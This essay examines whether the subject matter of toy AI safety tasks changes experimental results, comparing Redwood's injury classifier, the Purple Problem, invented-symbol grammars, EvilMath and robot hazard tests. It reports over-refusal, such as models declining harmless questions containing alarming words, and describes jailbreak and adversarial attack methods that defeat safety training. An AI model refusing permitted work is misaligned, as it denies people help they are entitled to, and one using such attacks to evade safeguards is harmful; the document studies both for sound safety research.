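# Does the semantic content of a toy safety task change what the experiment shows?

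## Where the question comes from and what would answer it

A toy safety task, also called a testbed, is a small, checkable task that stands in for a real AI safety problem. Researchers use toy tasks because nobody can safely provoke and count the failures that worry them most, such as a powerful system deceiving its developers. A toy task takes few resources to run, and a failure on it hurts no one. Researchers hope that a method that works on the toy task will also work on the real problem.

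In a well-known example, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began trying in August 2021 to build a system that would continue short pieces of fiction without ever describing someone getting hurt. If a method of this kind fails and the system keeps describing injuries, the method may be bad at making models follow rules in general. Or the model may have had a poor grasp of what counts as an injury, or have picked up habits about violence that made this rule unusually hard to impose. A general problem with rule-following would be a warning about every rule, including the ones that matter, but if the problem is specific to injuries, researchers may have learned little about anything else. If the method succeeded, it would be just as unclear whether the result applied to other rules.

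### Models, training and the injury task

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It produces writing by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers usually build a model in stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. This gives the model a pretraining prior, which is its set of expectations and associations about nearly everything people write about. For example, it assigns a higher probability to a wound a few lines after a sword is drawn, and it associates blood with pain. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen examples that adapts the model to some purpose. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

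So by the time a researcher adds an experimental rule, the model already has tendencies related to the rule's subject. Any such rule has a structure, which is its logical form (for instance, "given three sentences, write a fourth that does not introduce X"), and a content, which is what X is. Changing X from injuries to the colour purple changes the content but keeps the structure. A rule against purple would be an arbitrary constraint, meaning one with no moral or emotional weight.

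*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood's task. A generator fine-tuned on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and proposes one more. A classifier then scores the proposal for whether it introduces a new physical injury to any character. The system rejects any proposal that scores above a threshold and generates another until one passes. The team strengthened the classifier with adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a model fails and training on them. Contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe, and the team added those passages to the training data.

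The injury stood in for a catastrophe. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) gave "kill everyone" and "deceive your creators" as examples of what a future system must never do. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries for practical reasons. They wanted failures that people without special training could recognise, and a task that fairly small models could manage. They also wanted a rule that only people could check. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan (2022) that research must eventually deal with tasks that nobody can formally specify, and that researchers with an automatic checker are tempted to use it far more often than they could in reality. The team acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that it had not achieved its original aim of a system that never produced an injurious completion.

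Redwood ran into the problem of understanding almost at once. In one snippet that Shlegeris discusses, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the continuation reports only that a few of them did something and "were successful". Some of the team's classifiers rated this harmless. Shlegeris suspected that the models had not worked out what the priests had succeeded in doing. To check, he gave the whole passage to several generators to continue. The smaller ones wrote as if nothing bad had happened to Fil, while the largest version of GPT-3 got it right. He therefore did not count the case as an egregious failure. The team's general policy then was to excuse an injury that the generator did not understand either, because the project was about systems doing something bad on purpose. But he was unsure whether this policy was right, or how often a model would have to continue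 a story as though someone were hurt to count as understanding the injury.

### The forum exchange

The argument over whether the choice of injuries mattered took place in a comment thread on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Alex Ray, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, opened it with a comment that appears to date from January 2022. Ray was "pretty confident" that adversarial training would not work for aligning language models, because they can combine concepts. If trainers want to ban the concept of violent harm to a person, they can penalise a passage in which someone gets cut with a knife. But to keep the model generally useful, they have to allow passages about using a knife to cook and cut up food. The model therefore still has the concepts of people, knives and cutting, and can recombine them into the banned one. Ray expected this to hold even if someone managed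 to remove the original concept. Ray preferred to let the model learn the whole range of human writing, including violence, and then control it with prefixes, which are pieces of text placed before the model's output that set out the contexts in which certain content is inappropriate.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Shlegeris credits with suggesting the project, replied that nobody was trying to remove concepts or limit what a model could think about. The goal was a model that never deliberately tries to kill everyone, though it certainly could. (Ray's later comment quotes part of this reply without naming Christiano, but *All of A Ray's Comments + Replies* names him.) Ray asked what that had to do with fiction in which no human comes to harm. Christiano wrote that avoiding injuries "is just an arbitrary thing not to do". He said the project chose injuries because they were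 fairly easy to avoid and because their moral connotations helped people remember which direction was good. He added that, in retrospect, a neutral predicate might plausibly have been better, "to avoid confusion".

In that last remark, Christiano seems to be concerned that people might mistakenly think the project is about violence. He did not say that a neutral rule would have produced different numbers.

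Ray thought the word "arbitrary" was close to the crux. Ray's intuition was that it is very hard to get current language models to stop doing something they already do, or are already likely to do, and easier to train them to do it only in certain contexts. Ray was assuming that the models were pretrained on a large amount of natural language and are used to generate text by sampling, and that "not doing" something means putting no probability on the sequences of words that would count as doing it. Ray called the claim a conjecture and thought it was probably testable.

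Ray's two arguments have different implications for whether content matters. The argument about recombination applies to almost any concept. For example, a model banned from mentioning purple can still mention the colour of a ripe aubergine. This argument distinguishes rules about meanings from rules about exact strings of letters, but it gives no reason to think injuries are special. The argument about likelihood does single out some rules, because a model is far more likely to write about some things than others. But it gives violence no special status either, since it implies that a ban on the word "the" should be worse than a ban on wounds.

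### Structure or content

Two positions grow out of this exchange, though neither Ray nor Christiano put them in quite these terms.

On the structure view, the result of a toy task depends on its logical form. In Redwood's task, failures are rare, identifying them takes human effort, and an adversary looks for gaps. A future catastrophe would have the same features, and the task would have them whether it forbade injuries or hats. The view allows some rules to be harder than others. Christiano himself said that injuries were chosen partly because they are easy to avoid, which implies that the choice affects difficulty. The view does require that comparisons between training methods hold across rules. If adversarial training beats ordinary training on injuries, it should also do so on hats, perhaps by a different margin.

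On the content view, the subject of the rule is a confound, a second factor that comes along with the one a researcher wants to study, so that the result could be due to either. Suppose a teacher tests a pupil's long division with ten problems about cricket averages, and the pupil gets most of them wrong. The teacher cannot tell from the marks whether the trouble is division or cricket, because every problem contained both. It would help to set the same sums about apples as a matched control, a version of the task that differs from the original only in the feature under test.

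The confound lies more in what people conclude from Redwood's experiment than in the experiment itself. The team tested classifiers with and without adversarial training on the same subject, injuries, so that choice of subject doesn't make the comparison unfair. It becomes a problem when someone treats the result as a finding about rules in general. People have interpreted the project in different ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an account for general readers, presents it as a test of whether AIs can learn categories. On that reading, the experiment studies the model's grasp of the concept, so "arbitrary" is the wrong word for the concept.

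### Four ways content could matter

The claim that content matters is too vague to test. Content could matter in at least four ways, and each could affect the result in either direction.

Ray's conjecture concerns prior probability, which is how likely the model is to produce the forbidden content before any intervention. When that content is likely, the rule is harder to keep because there is more to suppress, but trainers have plenty of failures to learn from. When it is unlikely, the rule is easy to keep on average, but the remaining failures are hard to find, and a method that does nothing can appear to work. A model that breaks the rule in one sentence out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through a test of 1,000 sentences without a failure, even with no safety training. If it breaks the rule in one sentence out of ten, it has practically no chance. Redwood had to deal with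 this problem because, as Shlegeris reports, less than 1% of randomly chosen fan fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury. The team therefore picked story openings where one was more likely, but labellers still marked only 10% of the initial training snippets as injurious, according to Ziegler and colleagues. Prior probability therefore depends on the prompts as well as the concept, since injuries that are rare across fan fiction are not rare in a sword fight.

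Learned association is a link the model has already formed between one concept and others. Refusal training, for example, links violence with declining. A model with that link may keep a no-injury rule partly because it already tends to avoid the subject, and an experimenter could credit the new method with an effect of the earlier training. The link can also hurt performance when the task requires telling harmful scenes from harmless ones, since the model may avoid a harmless scene in a kitchen or a hospital. Associations can also mislead a classifier that relies on words like "blood". In one of the failures Shlegeris lists, the narrator fires a gun at a man and then reports only that it had the expected effect. Redwood's generator and classifier were not chat models with refusal training, so repeating the injury task on a present-day assistant would introduce an association that the original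 experiment largely lacked.

Another factor is representation, the way a model encodes a concept in its weights (the numbers that training fixes) and its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). If a model encodes injury in one pattern that appears whenever someone gets hurt, a method can find that pattern and act on it. If stabbing, poisoning and falling downstairs have little in common inside the model, a method may fix one and miss the rest. But the model might also use a single injury pattern for medicine or sport, and suppressing it would then do damage there. The model has to learn an invented symbol from scratch, but there are few existing connections to disturb.

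Boundary clarity is how sharply a concept is defined, and so how far people agree about what it covers. Under Redwood's official rules, damage to skeletons and robots did not count as injury. Because the stories were fan fiction, the labellers then had to ask about vampires, who are undead but quite humanlike, and about the Terminator, who is a cyborg. Disagreement over such cases adds noise to the training data and makes it hard to decide whether some outputs are failures. But a vague rule can also be easier to satisfy than a sharp one, because a grader may accept borderline cases. Most writers would find "Never use the letter e" very hard to follow, even though its boundary is perfectly clear.

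The four routes overlap. A concept that is common in pretraining will tend to have a higher prior probability, more associations and probably a better-formed representation. So a difference in results between two tasks does not, by itself, show which property was responsible.

### What evidence would separate the positions

The most direct test would repeat Redwood's experiment with a matched control, using a neutral event that still takes a human reader to spot, such as a character sitting down. A banned word would be a worse control because a computer can check for it instantly. Using one would remove the expensive human judgement that, in Ziegler's view, made the task more realistic, so the structure would change along with the content. Experimenters could select story openings so that sitting down came up about as often as injury, check that labellers agreed about it to a similar degree,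 and give both versions the same models, number of labels and contractors trying to break them. Prior probability and boundary clarity would then be roughly equal, leaving association and representation as the main differences.

Similar results on the two tasks would favour the structure view. A gap would show that content affects difficulty, which almost everyone would accept, so it would be more informative to run at least two methods on both tasks. The modest form of the structure view would hold if adversarial training did better on both injuries and sitting down, whatever the size of the gap, but not if the ranking flipped. Results for any two concepts could match or differ by chance, so the comparison would need many concepts.

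Identifying the route responsible requires experiments that vary one property at a time. To isolate prior probability, a researcher can hold the concept fixed and change the prompts, from quiet scenes to fights. Comparing a pretrained model with a refusal-trained version of the same model would show how much that training contributes to keeping the rule. To test Ray's conjecture, a researcher can compare a ban imposed everywhere with one imposed only after a certain prefix, and see whether the advantage of the prefix grows as the forbidden content becomes more likely.

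Before any of this, the easiest check on the model that keeps writing about injuries is to show it the sentences that broke the rule and ask, separately, whether anyone in them got hurt. If it reliably answers yes, failure to recognize injuries is a poor explanation, and the method more probably fails to make the model act on what it recognizes. If it answers no, as the smaller models in effect did with Fil, the experiment has not yet tested whether the model can follow the rule.

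## Toy safety tasks about injuries, a banned word and invented symbols

A system can break a rule because its definition of what the rule forbids is wrong, or because the definition is right but the system produces the forbidden output anyway. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, separate these failures by dividing any defence into definition and enforcement. Definition means deciding which outputs are unsafe, either with written rules or with a classifier trained on examples. Enforcement means preventing the system from producing them, by retraining the model, screening prompts or filtering outputs.

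This split helps compare three toy tasks with very different content: Redwood's rule against injuries, a rule against the word "purple", and a rule about invented symbols. The experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are small by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

### Teaching a filter what counts as an injury

Enforcement was simple in Redwood's system because the generator tried again whenever the filter rejected a sentence. Nearly all the difficulty was in defining an injury. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to count a completion as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, including illness and death. More than 100 people labelled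 snippets, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Labellers could answer yes, no or unsure, and the team treated "unsure" as yes in training to make the classifier cautious.

The classifier was a language model with 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), first trained on 166,210 labelled snippets. The team then attacked it in three ways. First, contractors wrote 1,492 snippets intended to fool it. Then GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the team kept the 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier passed as safe, although labellers found an injury in only about a fifth of them. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 rewrites of passages that already contained injuries, using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. For the final comparison, the team trained four classifiers, adding the data from one more kind of attack each time and removing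 the same number of ordinary snippets.

Labellers found injuries in 2.4% of about 100,000 snippets not selected for violence. Filtering with the first classifier, which had no adversarial training, cut the estimated rate to 0.003%. To achieve this, the team set a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence that the classifier scored above roughly 0.2%. The filter rejected more than half of the generator's sentences, but human raters liked the remaining ones almost as much as unfiltered ones. Ziegler and colleagues warn that this may be specific to open-ended storytelling, where many continuations are about equally good.

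Adversarial training made no measurable difference to the 0.003% figure. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the test, which is too few to tell them apart. Adversarial training did help against deliberate attack, because contractors took about twice as long to produce a successful rewrite against the final classifier as against the first.

The definition was so broad that some of the misses barely seem like failures. In one completion that all four classifiers passed, a speaker mentions remembering a past life, which implies that somebody once died. The researchers called it "technically injurious". Labellers disagreed about 0.39% of the ordinary test snippets and about 10.2% of the adversarial ones. The contractors had to lower the classifier's score while keeping an injury in the text, so they tended to produce cases where people were unsure.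 Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had tested against a narrow definition and trained on a wider one, which would have left a safety margin.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, the team said that the tone of its original announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. It also reported that, with a 50% cut-off, the classifier judged more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites to be safe, although labellers had marked most such rewrites as injurious. The real filter used a far stricter cut-off, so it would not necessarily have let 99% of them through. But about 6,000 adversarial examples had not taught the classifier to recognise injuries described in this way.

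The other result was a single passage that Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, constructed with the rewriting tools. It describes a gentle scene about flowers and a garden, and then a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass even the strict filter. Finding the example took around 40 minutes.

### Failures of understanding

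The team concluded that many of these failures revealed little about alignment because the model had not understood that anyone was hurt, which was also why Shlegeris had excused the Fil snippet. The post calls this a capability failure, as opposed to a failure of intent. A bigger model would have improved the results, but no one would have learned how to stop a system that knows what it is doing. The team worries about catastrophes that take skill to cause, such as a system hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false readings, and a system able to do that could also avoid doing it.

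A commenter, Quintin Pope, gave the exploding-eyes passage to GPT-3 and asked whether it contained violence or injury. GPT-3 got it wrong when asked directly, but found the injury when prompted to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that the passage was built to fool Redwood's classifier, so another model's success was unsurprising, and that what mattered was how easily someone could find a failure in any given model. That is a fair point about the attack, but Pope's result suggests that a model can have the knowledge to recognise an injury and fail to use it in a quick judgement. If so, the distinction between not understanding and not acting on that understanding is less clear than the team's diagnosis implies.

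The diagnosis also bears on whether injuries were a good choice of content. A rule against injuries is easier to break by accident than many other rules. The team proposed keeping the subject but counting only injuries that the completion described vividly. It would have trained the generator to avoid these, with no separate classifier in the final system. A weak model would then rarely fail, because describing a wound vividly takes some understanding of wounds. This change would have affected what a failure meant as well as how often failures occurred.

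The team did not run that version and moved to simpler tasks, where a short program can check whether an output breaks the rule. When a commenter asked why the project was over, Ziegler said the team could learn faster in simpler settings, and the changes he had described would have meant more or less starting again. He had told Filan that the team planned to find out which attacks and training methods worked on simple rules, then scale back up to more sophisticated ones. That plan relies on the modest form of the structure view, though the team did not expect the answers to transfer perfectly.

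### Enforcing a rule that needs no judgement

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University devised the Purple Problem, in which a model breaks the rule only if it writes "purple", with or without a capital P. This leaves no borderline cases to argue about. The researchers wanted to know why defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safety training, kept failing. If poor definitions of unsafe output were to blame, the defences should work once the definition was perfect.

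The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions containing the word "purple", on 17 subjects ranging from sport to philosophy, and kept 285 for testing. They used three models with 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama-2-chat and an instruction-following version of Llama. Before being trained to avoid the word, the models did so in only 11% to 15% of answers. The researchers then used a method called direct preference optimisation, giving each model pairs of answers to the same question and training it to prefer the one without the word. After that, all three models avoided the word on every test question. When asked what colour red and blue make, one replied that it was a colour intermediate between the two.

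Kim and colleagues searched automatically for text that would make a particular model break its rule. When they added this text to the questions, the trained models avoided the banned word at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on examples of these inputs brought compliance on new inputs of the same kind back to 100%, but when the researchers repeated the search against the retrained models, compliance fell to between 0% and 8.7%. Defences that screened or rewrote the prompt also failed once the attack took them into account. The attacker in these tests had full access to the model, including its weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. Kim and colleagues justify this partly by arguing that attacks found on one model often work on others.

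The simplest defence did work. A program that blocks any answer containing the word will enforce the rule whatever the prompt says. The researchers also tried filtering on an existing benchmark for toxic language, where an automatic rating tool gave five models toxicity rates of 32% to 92%. When they used that tool to filter the answers, every rate dropped to zero, and the models' scores on a reading test did not change. The zeros were guaranteed because the same tool filtered and rated the answers. Such a filter also repeats every mistake in its definition of what to block. The classifier from another safety benchmark labelled 64.3% of one model's answers to harmless reading questions as harmful, including one that said the first Huguenot emigrants went to Switzerland and the Netherlands.

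Redwood's system was also an output filter, but it was fallible because a trained classifier only approximates the definition of an injury, whereas in the Purple Problem the string search is the definition. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a related theorem. If every string is a possible output, an error-free guard exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether an output is in the set. A ban on a string meets this condition, but a ban defined by meaning or effect cannot be enforced exactly by inspecting outputs. The theorem does not strictly apply to Redwood's snippets, which had a maximum length, because any finite set is decidable in principle, though in practice nobody could write the program.

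The injury project and The Purple Problem therefore differ in more than subject matter. The injury project mainly tested how well the forbidden output could be defined, and enforcement was almost trivial. The Purple Problem tested enforcement, using a rule that was trivial to define. That alone could explain a difference in their results, so such a difference would not show that violence behaves differently from a colour.

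Kim and colleagues conclude that methods which fail on such a simple rule are unlikely to cope with complicated ones. This follows if the ban on "purple" is the easier rule. It is certainly easier to judge, but it is less clear that it is easier for a model to follow. The test questions all contained the forbidden word, and the models used it in more than 85% of their answers before training, so by Ray's argument about likelihood the rule should be hard to follow. An attacker also needs only one word to succeed, while dangerous instructions have to be right over many sentences to be usable. However, ordinary training still reached 100% compliance on ordinary questions despite the high starting rate.

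The rule the models learned also involved meaning. Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French and checked for "violet", the French word for purple. The trained models avoided it in 98% or more of their answers, compared with 18% to 37% for the untrained ones, although the training had targeted only the English word. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers had used French performance to choose among training settings. Another setting for Llama-2-chat gave full compliance in English but only about 75% in French. Training against hostile inputs then reduced French compliance to between 25% and 73%. Even so, the researchers had specified a string of letters and the models had learned something closer to a rule about a colour, because a familiar word brings its associations with it even when it seems neutral.

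### Symbols with no prior meaning

Researchers can remove those associations by training a small model from scratch on symbols that mean nothing outside the experiment. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* with a formal grammar, a set of rules for generating strings of symbols. Their strings contain tokens such as "2n" and "3b". Each string comes with two instruction symbols, each standing for a fixed rule that replaces every token with another. The model has to apply both rules and write out the result.

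The task imitates requests such as "design a bicycle", which combine an instruction with an object. Jain and colleagues point out that neither "design" nor "bomb" makes a request unsafe by itself, since people can ask for the history of bombs, so they made safety depend on the combination. They divided part of the grammar into two groups of branches and used ten instruction symbols in safety training. Eight of the symbols were safe and two were unsafe with strings from one group, and the numbers were reversed for the other group. The correct response to an unsafe combination was a null symbol in every position, which stood for a refusal.

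The model had about 3 million parameters and had not been trained on text about violence or any other subject. The researchers first taught it to carry out all the instructions, then compared three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on correct responses, direct preference optimisation, and a form of unlearning that makes the unwanted response less likely while reinforcing the wanted one. All three produced models that were at least 98% accurate on safe combinations and gave the null response to more than 99% of unsafe ones.

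The models' safety training failed on inputs that differed from the training examples. Some mixed safe and unsafe parts. Others used an instruction symbol that was absent from safety training but meant the same as one that was included. On the two most effective kinds of attack, the models carried out the instructions with 92% to 100% accuracy. On a weaker kind, which paired a safe instruction with an unsafe one, accuracy ranged from 27% to 93% depending on the training. Supervised fine-tuning gave the least protection.

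Jain and colleagues then found that, after safety training, safe and unsafe inputs produced two separate clusters of activations. The weight changes from training pushed activations in directions that the original weights hardly used, and they strongly affected unsafe inputs but barely affected safe ones. Successful attacks produced activations resembling those of safe inputs, so the changes had little effect on them. The researchers also increased the weight changes beyond what training had produced, which made the model trained with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to attack without harming its performance on safe inputs. This result is stronger evidence that the weight changes cause the refusals than the clusters alone.

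To check the findings on real models, the researchers compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They assembled 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts with the same two-part form, such as designing a cycle (safe) and designing a bomb (unsafe). The two clusters appeared in the chat models. In Llama-2, the weight changes also pointed mainly in directions that the original weights hardly used.

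This check captured the effects of instruction training and safety training together, because Meta had not released a Llama-2 with only instruction training. The prompts also reintroduced ordinary content, since the unsafe ones involved subjects such as hijacking aeroplanes and poisoning the environment. The difference in subject alone is a poor explanation for the clusters, because the pretrained Llama-2 had been trained on text about all these subjects and did not show them.

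The study shows that a mechanism of this kind, along with its characteristic weakness, can arise in a model with no concept of harm. It is weaker evidence that a rule's content makes no difference in a model that has one. Some of the resemblance to real chatbots is also by design, since the researchers based their attacks on categories that others had drawn up from jailbreaks of real models, and based the null response on stock refusals.

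### What recurs and what cannot be compared

The three experiments differ in much more than their subject matter.

| | Injuries | "Purple" | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the safety training changed | A filter separate from the generator | The model that writes the answers | The model that writes the answers |
| Size of that model | 304 million parameters | 7 billion | About 3 million |
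| Judge of a failure | Human labellers | A string search | The rules that generated the data |
| Forbidden behaviour beforehand | 2.4% of completions | 85% to 89% of answers | The model had learned to follow every instruction |
| Main source of difficult inputs | Contractors with editing tools | Automatic search with full access to the model | Variations built from the grammar |
| Measure of resistance to attack | Working time per successful example | Share of answers without the word | Accuracy in following the instructions |

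In each case, a system that was almost perfect on ordinary inputs failed on inputs chosen to defeat it. The tasks involved an emotionally loaded subject, a familiar neutral word and meaningless symbols, so a model does not need any associations with violence to fail in this way. This supports the structure view about whether the weakness exists, but not about how large it is.

In both the injury project and the Purple Problem, adversarial training also protected mainly against the kinds of attack it had included. Redwood's team suspected that much of its measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot signs of contractors' rewrites. The purple models resisted new inputs from the search they had trained against, but not inputs from a fresh search, and they did worse in French. These are only two subjects, but they are very different and the results were similar.

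These results don't show which rule was hardest to impose, because a doubling of contractors' working time can't be converted into a percentage of answers without "purple". The strength of the attack also depended on the content. An automated attack needs an automatic way to check whether it succeeded, and a string search can do this for "purple". Ziegler told Filan that Redwood's team also tried automated attacks, but still needed people to check whether an altered passage described an injury. The injury filter may therefore look sturdier than the purple models partly because injuries are harder for a machine to check, which made the attacks on the filter weaker. In that case, the content would affect the result without changing how well the model keeps the rule.

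If compliance is 100% on ordinary questions and close to zero under attack, there is also no room for an effect of content to show up. A moderately strong attack would be more useful for comparing tasks with different content. The grammar study's mixed instructions were such an attack, and their results varied enough to separate the training methods.

Nobody seems to have published a repetition of the Purple Problem on newer models. A reader asked under Redwood's retrospective whether the team planned to repeat the injury work with larger models, but got no reply there. The purple test would be cheaper to repeat because it needs no labellers. But a stronger model would improve the injury test more, because it would probably misread far fewer scenes, and the remaining failures would be closer to the kind Redwood set out to study.

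## Experiments that keep the task and change the words

A matched control is the most direct way to find out how a task's subject matter affects the results. The injury, purple and symbol experiments could not show this, even together. In a matched control, the researcher changes only the words, keeping the numbers, rules and correct answer the same, and gives both versions to the same model. If the results differ by more than chance, the words must have caused the difference.

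Psychologists have run experiments like this on people for decades. Take the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and so roses are flowers. Replacing roses with cats shows that the argument is invalid, but people tend to accept the original because they believe its conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) calls this a content effect and reviews several studies that found it in language models too. Entrants in a 2026 research competition were asked to build systems that resist it. The organisers divided each system's accuracy by a penalty that grew with how much believability influenced its answers, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one entry.

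Arithmetic gives a simpler example. A model reads that Sam has two apples and buys three more, and has to say how many Sam has now. If a researcher changes the apples to bombs, the answer is still five and a program can still check it. Suppose the model gets 95% of the apple sums right but only 60% of the bomb sums. The harmful subject may be the cause, but bombs are also rare in school arithmetic, and the model might do worse on any unusual subject. Asking about unicorns helps separate these explanations, because unicorns are unusual in sums but harmless. If the model also gets 60% on unicorns, unfamiliarity is enough to explain the drop. If it gets 95%, harm is the better explanation.

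How the model fails also matters. It may refuse to answer, or it may try to answer and get the sum wrong. The words could change its willingness to answer without changing its ability to do the sum, or the reverse.

### Sums about bombs and unicorns

For *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) needed questions that a model would refuse but whose answers they could check. They started with GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems, and told GPT-4o to rewrite the problems around subjects such as drug trafficking and bomb-making without changing the numbers or the logic. In the example they gave it, a man who sells watermelons at two dollars each becomes a black-market dealer selling vials of poison at the same price. They called the resulting dataset EvilMath, then made UnicornMath by replacing the harmful references with things like magical potions, mythical creatures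 and rare gemstones.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, refused 92.8% of the EvilMath questions, although the answer to each was only a number. The way the team built the dataset raised this figure, because when Claude answered a rewritten question, the team tried another harmful subject, up to five times, until Claude refused. If each wording had an independent 41% chance of being refused, five attempts would produce refusals on about 93% of the questions. The refusal rate for a single harmful wording could therefore be far below 92.8%.

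The unicorn version served mainly as a filter. The team kept an EvilMath question only if the model under test had correctly answered its unicorn version. This was sensible, because GPT-4o might have garbled the sum while rewriting it. But it means Claude had correctly answered the unicorn version of every remaining question, so the comparison cannot show how often Claude refuses or miscalculates a sum that is merely strange. It also provides little evidence about hard questions, since the filter removed those Claude got wrong.

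The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 95.1% on the original school problems but only 52.0% on UnicornMath, a harmless rewording of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku got only 56.5% of UnicornMath right. The Llama model's drop of 43 percentage points came either from the strange subjects or from rewriting that damaged some of the questions. Someone who compared problems about bombs directly with the original problems about apples could easily have blamed the whole drop on the harmful content.

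Nikolić and colleagues also made Llama 3.1 models refuse ordinary maths questions that didn't mention bombs. Instructing the models not to answer maths questions produced refusal rates of 69.5%, 99.6% and 78.3% in the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the two smaller models on examples of refusals produced rates of 95.1% and 95.5%. Developers can evidently make a model refuse a subject that has no harmful meaning. These rates don't show whether it is easier to make models refuse questions about bombs, because those questions were tested on different models and, unlike the ordinary ones, had been reworded until the model refused.

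Harmful wording had much less effect in a similar dataset. In *SafeMath*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) reworded about 1,900 GSM8K problems to include violence, fraud, abuse and other harmful subjects, keeping the quantities the same. They tested five models, four of them trained specifically for mathematics, and reported little loss of accuracy. Two of the five were built from Llama models that had only been pretrained, so they had probably never learned to refuse such subjects. This suggests that Claude's refusals came from its safety training and that mentioning bombs does not in itself make arithmetic harder. However, Basu and colleagues kept only problems that another maths model could solve in their harmful form, which would have removed many of the cases where the wording interfered.

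### Harmless requests that sound alarming

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, ran a more tightly controlled test of refusal on eight newer open models with up to 27 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. For each model, they collected harmless questions that it tended to refuse, then replaced one word in each question with a synonym not associated with harm. For example (invented here), "How do I kill a frozen program?" would become "How do I stop a frozen program?" Each model answered every version ten times.

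This single replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that the researchers expected to be unimportant changed the rate by at most 2 points, which was within the range of chance. This control rules out the possibility that any edit would have lowered the refusal rate. But Zhang and colleagues chose the important word using measurements of the model's internal activations, so replacing an average word would have less effect.

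They also took 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused and added an unrelated word to the end of each. Ten words that they had measured as the most alarming, mostly sexual or violent terms, raised refusal by 37 points compared with neutral words. This larger effect can't be attributed to wording alone, because in 98.6% of the refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request, so the task had changed too. Replacing a word with a synonym is therefore a better-matched control than adding one.

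Safety training can also lead a model to associate a word or phrase with harm because it appeared in harmful examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the example of a training question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents. Without the harmful parts, it becomes a question about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". Models tended to refuse harmless questions like this, and refused less often as researchers reworded them to be less like the training question. Filing cabinets have no harmful meaning, so this is a clear case of learned association. A researcher who picked office paperwork as a neutral subject might not know that the model had learned to associate it with harm.

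A model's willingness to comply also depends on what it is asked to do with the harmful material. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes a design that keeps the task the same, such as translation or judging sentiment, and varies whether the text is ordinary, alarming but safe, or harmful. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compares tasks instead. When asked to translate harmful text, a group of models that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro produced harmful output 51% of the time on average, more than for any other task. A refusal rate measured on one kind of request may therefore not hold for another, even when the harmful content is the same.

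### Robots and matched hazards

Chatbots have usually had refusal training before anyone tests them, so it is hard to tell how harmful meaning would affect them without it. Vision-language-action models, which control robots, offer a way to study this. They take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned about the world from text and pictures, then train it on demonstrations of physical tasks.

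*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that need nearly the same movements but differ in whether the result is dangerous. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a hot stove. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or an electrical socket. The researchers trained four models only on demonstrations of the safe tasks, then tested them on both kinds. None of the demonstrations showed a robot declining a task.

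They also tested one of the models, π0, on a real robot arm, using five families of tasks. Each family had two safe instructions and one unsafe one, and the robot attempted each instruction 100 times. The team used harmless stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin for a baby. The robot succeeded in 46.0% of its attempts at safe instructions and 39.6% of its attempts at unsafe ones. When the instruction was to hand something to the baby, it succeeded in 89% of safe attempts and 82% of unsafe ones.

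Harmful meaning therefore had little effect by default. The unsafe rate was lower in all five families, but simulations suggest that this came from failures at the final step rather than from caution. Chen and colleagues recorded whether a robot reached the last point before the damage was done, even if it then dropped the object or missed. In the socket task, π0 got that far in 80% of unsafe attempts and 78% of safe ones. It may sometimes have failed after that point because it had never been trained with those objects.

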